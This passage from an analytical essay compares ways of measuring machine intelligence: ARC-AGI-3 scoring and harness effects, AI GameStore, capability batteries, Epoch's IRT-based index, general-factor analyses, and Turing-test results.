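where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the machine's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions. A machine that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A machine that needs only 8 would score 156% without the cap, but gets 115%. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115%.)

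The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a machine that completes the first four gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games. Very different performances can produce similar final scores. A machine that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, and one that matches the baseline on the first two of five levels and then gets stuck scores 20%.

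To save money, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, because a level completed that slowly would score less than 4%. But a stopped model also cannot attempt the later levels, which carry more weight, even if it would have understood the game by level 2.

### What 100% means for people

The baseline comes from members of the public who each played a game once, without instructions, at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts.

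ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so the baseline describes the more successful players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

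At launch, the baseline was even stricter because it was set by the second-best player, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 because one lucky choice by a fast player could set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match. It also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% at that time. Together, the changes raised the scores of people and machines by only about half a percentage point.

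### The results of 2026

The leading models did extremely badly at launch, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two newer models and found that they often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the container turn and the paint go on, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its piece. It played the second level on the same belief, which didn't work there, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout.

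In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It was the first leading model to finish a whole game in a verified test, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so poorly, and it looked at the harness, the software that sets a model's memory, tools and form of input during a test.

ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and any short notes it had written. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames, fewer than the roughly 50 actions people take to complete one level of the game vc33.

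OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's private reasoning and the other, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But Opus 5 appears to have played the harder semi-private games, so the figures don't show which model is better.

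ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with both kinds of memory. ARC Prize's *standard harness* lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A *provider adapter* uses the developer's software to preserve reasoning and summarise long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, the score barely depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

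ARC Prize announced its latest results on 4 December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter, the first model to do so, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness. The table shows how much the harness mattered:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
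| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

### Testing the model or the whole system

ARC Prize uses a standard harness because a custom one can contain its designers' intelligence. It hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

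Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against everything they had seen, and use it to plan. This is a general method, and the models themselves stayed the same. But the researchers used only the public games. When a game scored below 80%, they also replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

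Entries in the foundation's contest must run without internet access, so the results show how far purpose-built systems can go without the leading models. Faisal gives the winning score on ARC-AGI-3 as 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a freely available model and a single graphics card. The entry's agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts.

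OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results, said he would exclude harnesses made for the benchmark but accept general settings "that are available to all API users". He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

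This is a sensible boundary, especially when comparing machines with people. The people who set the baseline remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. Even a very intelligent person would play badly if they lost every thought after each move. The standard harness also puts models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at the greatest disadvantage, which may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on it than Claude Fable 5.2.

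Still, the standard harness tests a useful skill. A model can write down anything it will need later, so a low score partly reflects a failure to do so. People who use a model through software with limited memory will run into the same weakness.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes further and credits the harness with the 99.9%. She reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, far above its best result on the standard harness, which is strong evidence that memory mattered more than extra reasoning. But her title overstates the case. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory and scored only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the difference between those results must come from the model. Constantin is right that many reports misleadingly compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness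 and should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

No harness can measure how efficient a model is in Chollet's sense. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but actions are only one of the resources that learning requires. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize's human testers received between about $13 and $21 a game. The score also doesn't account for prior knowledge. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, and the number of actions it used wouldn't show this.

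### Sampling from the games people play

ARC Prize designs its own games and keeps as much culture out of them as possible. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It proposes measuring human-like general intelligence by how well a machine learns any game that people might design for one another, with more weight on games that people are more likely to create and share. The paper contrasts this with universal distributions, which consist mostly of games nobody would want to play. Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, had earlier worked on tests with randomly generated environments.

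The first version, from February 2026, covers 100 short computer games. The researchers made them as follows:

1. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.
2. A language model picked out games that would work in a few minutes of play, produce a numerical score and need little specialist knowledge.
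3. Another language model wrote a simplified version of each game, and software tested it for errors.
4. A person played the new version and told the model what to fix. The whole process took about half an hour a game.

The researchers recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes. Seven AI models played the same games. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the harness paused the game every second to let the model choose its next moves. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, which gave it more guidance than a player of ARC-AGI-3 has.

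The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaved.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which gives very low scores a large influence. A model that scored 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8.5%, but an ordinary average of 18%. The researchers also counted every score below 1% as 1%, since a single zero would otherwise make the whole result zero. If the model in the example had scored zero on its 35 bad games, a minimum of 0.1% instead of 1% would have reduced its result to 3.8%. People were clearly far ahead, but the exact size of the gap depends on the type of average and the minimum score used.

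These results also come from models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months of its release, so the results are a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

### Do human games measure closeness to humans?

Neither test needs a judge or gives the machine a person to imitate. But people write or choose the games, their results or ratings decide which games stay in, and their scores set the baseline. A machine might therefore do well because its abilities happen to resemble ours. Legg and Hutter's example of the rats suggests that a game on a screen would be a poor test of an animal that learns mainly through smell.

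The designers accept much of this. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and Ying and colleagues say they want to measure human-like intelligence. Human games are a reasonable choice for that purpose, but a weaker basis for claims about intelligence in general.

The selection of games also favours people, because ARC Prize removed or revised any game that fewer than two testers could finish. The collection therefore has no games that a machine could learn but no tester could finish. The gap between people and machines at launch was real, but it was measured on games chosen because people can solve them. Scores are also capped at 100%, so ARC-AGI-3 can't show how far GPT-6.2 Astra is above the baseline, or distinguish it from a better player. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will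 test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027.

Even so, ARC-AGI-3 differs from Turing's game, where a machine that answers too quickly or too well gives itself away. In ARC-AGI-3, a machine gains by using fewer actions than people, up to the cap, and its style of play doesn't matter. On French's island, the equivalent would be timing a machine over a course laid out by seagulls, instead of checking whether it looks like a seagull on radar. A jet might win such a race without resembling a seagull, though a submarine couldn't enter. To find out how much a high score depends on the choice of games, a tester could also give the same system randomly generated environments, where people had no advantage over a simple learning algorithm in 2011.

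## Test batteries of separate abilities and the single score

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to see the grid, remember earlier moves, work out the rules and plan ahead. When a model fails a game, its score doesn't show which of these it did badly. A test battery contains separate tests of perception, memory, reasoning, planning and learning, and the tester reports a result for each, as Wechsler did for people.

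### Ten faculties and a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

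Some abilities are hard to separate. A single wrong answer could come from a memory problem, where the system learned a fact and later forgot it, or from a learning problem, where it recalls old facts but can't update them.

The proposed procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on several tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results.
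2. Give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages. According to the paper, a system above the human median in every faculty matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but that half may be different people each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all ten, so almost everybody would beat a median system at something. Human abilities correlate, so more people than that would be below the median in all ten, but still far fewer than half. For the same reasons, few people would be above the median in all ten.

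The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. DeepMind thinks existing tests can't yet produce reliable profiles, and it sees large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

The proposal is to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work together. But tools can change what a test measures. If the system can search the web, a question about a historical event tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

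### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already scored two real models. They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as touch and movement. Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points:

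| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These totals are old. The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still relied on the 2025 scores. GPT-5 is several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so its 57% is weak evidence of how current systems would score.

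DeepMind wants to test a large sample of people and measure each system against it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tasks from human test batteries but report no human sample. Their definition is a list of tasks that anybody can try on a model and grade by hand. They accept that different graders could arrive at different totals, so a human judge's opinion can still affect the score, although nobody has to mistake the machine for a person.

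How the points are divided within each ability is also a choice. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while calculus is worth 2. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten broad abilities equally to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage means it couldn't retain new information from one session to the next. One sample question asks the model to summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before. Software that saves the draft and puts it back into the model's input would solve this particular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and won't be enough for tasks that build up weeks of context. DeepMind's framework measures what a system accomplishes, however it does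 so, so using the saved draft would count if the software were part of the system.

ARC-AGI-3 raises the same question about harnesses. Someone who wants to know whether a product will remember their draft should test the whole product. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning matters more for predicting performance on much longer tasks, but a test that lasted several weeks would measure that directly.

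### A test of perception

The visual score shows how coarse these points are. GPT-5 got 2 of 4 points for perceiving images and video, 2 of 3 for generating them, and none for visual reasoning or for scanning a complicated picture. Its auditory score was also uneven, with full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or for judging whether invented words rhyme.

A dedicated benchmark gives a more precise result. DeepMind's Perception Test, released in 2023, uses about 11,600 videos with an average length of 23 seconds. DeepMind had around 100 people film scripted scenes for the test, so models couldn't have seen the videos online. In some scenes, somebody hides an object under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the viewer has to say where the object ends up. Other questions are about what would have happened if something in the scene had been different. The benchmark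 also tests whether a system can follow an object or a point through a video and find when a sound or action occurs.

In the multiple-choice part, each question has three possible answers. People got 91.4% right and the best model of 2023 got 46.2%. In early 2025 Alibaba reported 73.2% for its open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Guessing alone would give 33.3%, so the raw percentages make weak models look better than they are. If a solver either knows the answer or picks one at random, people knew 87% of the answers, the 2023 model 19% and Qwen 60%. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so Qwen's score doesn't show how far today's models are from people.

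### Animal-AI

Researchers can't explain a task to an animal or ask it for an answer, so they design situations in which its behaviour reveals what it understands. The Animal-AI tests apply this approach to machines. The agent moves around a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable objects. It receives an image from its own viewpoint and earns a reward for reaching a green or yellow ball that represents food.

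A test of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight, might show food rolling behind a wall. An agent that only approaches visible food will fail. In a detour test, the food is behind a transparent barrier, and the agent has to move away from the food at first to get around the barrier. Animal researchers use many variations of such tasks because an animal can pass a single one by a simple trick, such as always turning left.

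In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues ran a competition with 900 Animal-AI tests in ten categories. Entrants could train their programs in the arena with the same kinds of objects but didn't see the tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later compared 30 of the entries with 52 children aged 6 to 10. Children and programs did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and object permanence. Both did badly on tasks that required a tool.

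In 2024 another group connected language models that can process images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the arena. The models completed some of the tests without special training, but children did better. These models now rank far below the leaders, so the result no longer shows what machines can do.

The tests need no human judge, and an agent can take them without knowing any language. But the comparison with children doesn't show who learns faster, because the children had spent years handling real objects, while the competition's programs had to learn about objects in the arena.

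### How to average uneven scores

Suppose system A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 in four domains, and system B scores 68 in each. The better system depends on how the tester combines the scores:

| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by 4 | 70 | 68 | A |
| Geometric mean: multiply them and take the fourth root | 52 | 68 | B |
| Lowest score | 10 | 68 | B |

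With the arithmetic mean, 20 extra points in one domain make up for 20 missing points in another, but a very low score is much harder to offset with the geometric mean. A would need about 29 in its weak domain to tie with B.

Each mean suits a different use. If every job needs just one of the four abilities and all four are needed equally often, A succeeds 70% of the time and B 68%, so the arithmetic mean ranks them correctly. But if every job has four steps, each requiring a different ability, and the scores are the chances of completing each step, A succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 of the jobs, or 7%, and B in 0.68⁴, or 21%. Ranking by the geometric mean always gives the same order as ranking by these products.

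*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could then earn 9 points towards the total by scoring 90% on speed, even if it had no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

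The geometric mean has the same problem with zeros here as in AI GameStore. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total from 57% to 0%. With a minimum score of 1% the total would be 39%, and with a minimum of 0.1% it would be 31%.

### Item response theory and Epoch's index

Both means also treat the same percentage as equally impressive in every domain, but 70% on an easy test may take less ability than 40% on a hard one. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers from the same table of answers.

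The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, treating each benchmark as one question with a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that psychologists call the slope "discrimination" because a steep slope separates test takers of similar ability.

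Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, both have an estimated capability of 150, so Epoch can compare models that never took the same test. This is useful because, as Epoch notes, the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it no longer distinguishes them. In practice, Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores per model that are neither very high nor very low, since a single score could be a fluke.

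The software estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best fit all the results, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. This is circular, but it works because the models are linked by the benchmarks they have in common.

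The circularity makes the scale relative. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any expected score, because only C − D matters. Doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes wouldn't either. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 15 °C isn't 50% hotter than 10 °C.

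The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Suppose model P beats model Q at coding, and Q beats P at reading by the same margin. P gets the higher index if the collection has three coding benchmarks and one otherwise similar reading benchmark, and Q does if those counts are reversed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models can get low scores despite being very capable in their field. A model's score can also change when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, even if nobody retests it.

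Epoch AI's 2026 list of index scores gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, a score of 162. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166, and the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost the same. All four are clearly far ahead of GPT-4 on the index, but their intervals overlap too much to show which of them is best.

The index compares machines with each other, much as IQ compares people with each other. Its calculation uses no human norm group or baseline, although people write many of the benchmark questions.

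### Does one general factor run through the scores?

Epoch's formula gives each model a single capability score across all subjects. That score is a good summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. People's test scores follow this pattern, which is the basis of Spearman's g-factor.

To look for a similar factor in machines, researchers find the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this combination accounts for

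(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance, a standard measure of those differences. With five tests, the share is 20% if the scores are unrelated, 60% if every correlation is 0.5, and 90% if every correlation is 0.875. A share of 20% would therefore be no evidence of a general factor.

A general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. The shares reported for language models are higher. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 66% on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

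*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But it covered only 29 models, and the factors weren't independent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Separate abilities and a general factor can coexist, as they do in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

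A strong general factor doesn't show what causes it. If somebody gave the same tests to children aged 4 to 16, scores in arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing would all correlate, largely because older children do better at everything. Language models have several possible equivalents of age:

- *Release date.* Newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so this explains only part of it.
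- *Size.* *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Correcting for release date doesn't remove this effect, because companies release large and small models together. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano on the same day, for example, and Epoch AI puts them at 150 and 141.
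- *Shared training data.* Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and often try to improve the same well-known benchmarks. Different tests may therefore reward the same preparation.

The correlation is still real, and if larger models are better at nearly everything, a single number is a useful summary, whatever the reason. But the correlation is weak evidence that models have one underlying ability that would carry over to tasks unlike those in their training. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what they measured achievement, which is closer to crystallized than to fluid intelligence. A similar correlation among models of the same size, trained on deliberately different data, would be better evidence of a single underlying ability.

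Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, Krakauer found that the factor's share was 92% on four benchmarks, compared with 64% among the newest group. But that group had only four models, too few to confirm a change.

Krakauer's other evidence comes from subtracting the general factor from scores on five benchmarks and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Much of this follows arithmetically from the five tests contributing almost equally to the general factor. Each model's five remainders therefore add up to almost zero, so a high remainder on one test has to be offset by low ones on others, and the average correlation would be about −0.25 even without any specialisation. The two clearly positive correlations, between competition mathematics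 and graduate-level science questions and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

### Rating what a question demands

Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a question that no model has solved yet, which is one reason Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty by description length instead. A single capability score can't explain why a model fails one question and solves another that is equally hard on average.

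In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed rating test questions by what they demand. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o, a language model, rated each question using written descriptions of the levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. The researchers compared the ratings of about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks with the results of 15 language models.

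A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in chemistry. It will probably solve a question that demands level 3 reasoning and level 1 chemistry, and fail one that demands level 1 reasoning and level 3 chemistry. Averaging the two demands would make the questions look equally hard.

The researchers then trained a program to predict from all 18 ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a program that always predicts success is right 80% of the time. Stronger evidence is that the ratings also predicted success better than methods based on the text of the questions on kinds of tasks that weren't in the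 program's training data.

The ratings can also reveal problems with construct validity. For example, one benchmark of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning but also required a good deal of specialised knowledge. A low score could therefore come from poor reasoning or missing facts, and the ratings help a tester choose questions that separate the two.

People still choose the scales and describe their levels, and GPT-4o learned from human writing how to apply those descriptions. If a question is hard for a reason that none of the 18 scales covers, such as an unusual way of splitting words into tokens, the ratings won't reflect that difficulty. But a tester can rate a question before any person or machine has tried to answer it, and then compare the prediction with the actual result.

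## The two kinds of test applied to the same systems

In their 2007 paper on universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter list twelve properties that a measure of intelligence should have and rate eleven proposals on each. These are their ratings for the four proposals that matter most for later work:

| Criterion | Turing test | Text compression | C-test | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
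| Valid: captures intelligence, not just part of it or something related | Debatable | Debatable | Debatable | Yes |
| Informative: gives a number, ideally an absolute one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide range: covers very low to superhuman intelligence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General: applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm | No | Debatable | Debatable | Yes |
| Dynamic: takes direct account of learning over time | Debatable | No | No | Yes |
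| Unbiased: favours no culture or species | No | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Fundamental: needs no revision as technology changes | No | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Formal: precise, ideally mathematical | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective: doesn't rely on opinions, such as those of judges | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fully defined: leaves nothing unspecified | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universal: not centred on humans | No | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
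| Practical: quick and automatic | Debatable | Yes | Yes | No |

Legg and Hutter give the Turing test no "yes" ratings and their own proposal eleven, though they concede that some of the ratings are debatable. Two of the criteria rule out the Turing test by definition, because a test with human judges can't be objective in this sense and a test of resemblance to people can't be universal. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can deceive people needs human judges and a test of resemblance to people, so counting the "yes" ratings doesn't show which test is better for every purpose.

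### Which ratings still hold

Most of the Turing test's ratings still hold, but its rating for "informative" should now be "debatable". In 2007 the result was usually a pass or a fail, whereas recent experiments report how often judges mistake the machine for the human. That rate still depends on who the judges are, since GPT-4.5 did better with judges recruited through Prolific than with student judges.

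Whether the test is practical is still debatable, but for a different reason. Legg and Hutter thought it offered researchers little guidance because no machine was close to passing. Machines now pass, and testers can collect results quickly. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players correctly judged which they were talking to in 68% of all games and in 60% of games with a machine. But the test isn't automatic, because machine judges are still less reliable than people, as the speech experiment showed.

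*Cultural Competence in Context* reports that the researchers in the Finnish experiment had preregistered a prediction that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This shows that a model can pass outside English, but the "no" for bias should stay, because a test in Finnish favours whoever knows Finland, just as a test on a California campus favours whoever knows its slang and lunch spots.

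Universal intelligence deserves a lower rating on two criteria, "unbiased" and "fully defined". Its ranking of agents depends on the reference machine, so the measure isn't fully defined until someone chooses one, and that choice can favour particular agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem in the same paper, so "debatable" would have been a fairer rating on both criteria even at the time.

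The C-test's validity is now more doubtful because a narrow program can match people on it. Its successor, C-test ONE, would also lose its "yes" for bias because its questions are mostly Western. Legg and Hutter's objection to text compression still applies. A young child knows a great deal about how to act in the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

None of the eleven proposals got a "yes" for both "dynamic" and "practical". AIQ now comes close for simple learning agents, though the full test would take a language model far too long. ARC-AGI-3 meets both criteria for language models. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two puzzle sets as measures of passive intelligence and the third as a test of adapting to interactive environments. But people wrote the games and set the baseline, so ARC-AGI-3 would get a "no" for "universal". It would also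 do badly on "fundamental", because ARC Prize has needed three versions since 2019 and plans a fourth. The rules of Turing's game have lasted much longer, although the meaning of a pass has changed with people's expectations of machines.

### Opposite results for the same system

Only a few systems have published results on both kinds of test:

| Test taker | Chosen as the human | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
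|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% with persona, 36% without | 10.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 59% with persona, 15 minutes | – | 9.9% |
| ELIZA | 23% | – | – |
| People | 27% against GPT-4.5 with persona | 64.2% | 60% |

The average puzzle scores for GPT-4.5 and for people come from ARC Prize. GPT-5's score, achieved with high reasoning effort, comes from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*. People lost to GPT-4.5 at seeming human but easily beat it at the puzzles.

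An imitation test can also fail to show a large difference in ability. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 did only slightly better than LLaMa-3.1-405B, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. These sources give no ARC score for that Llama model, but ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model is Best?* lists a later model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 4.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2.

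ELIZA is the most extreme case, since it only matches keywords and cannot work out a puzzle. Yet Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that judges took ELIZA for a human in 22% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. In the 2026 experiments, ELIZA again did about as well as the much more capable GPT-4o.

Jones and Bergen found that, in each group of judges, the lead of GPT-4.5 without the persona over ELIZA could have been due to chance. When the groups are combined, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133. If the games were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. GPT-4.5 without the persona was therefore probably somewhat better than ELIZA at seeming human, but the two differed far more in their other abilities.

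The persona doubled GPT-4.5's result without changing the model. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. This is a weakness if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, because the basic instructions had already told GPT-4.5 to convince the judge. But the weakness is narrow, and it is little evidence of how well the model would do at a task where it didn't have to hide what it was.

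GPT-4.5 failed the puzzles, but newer models do much better. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2, and IntuitionLabs lists two single models at 83% to 85% by early 2026, well above the human average. A current model may do well on both kinds of test, but the 2025 results still show that the tests measure different things, since a model could pass one while failing the other.

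### Human votes and performance indexes

Preference votes are easier to compare with performance scores because many models have both. Mitropolsky and colleagues list model rankings from Arena's votes, from an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks, and from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit leaks. These are the rankings of the six models that appear in all three:

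| Model | Arena votes | Artificial Analysis | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 2 |
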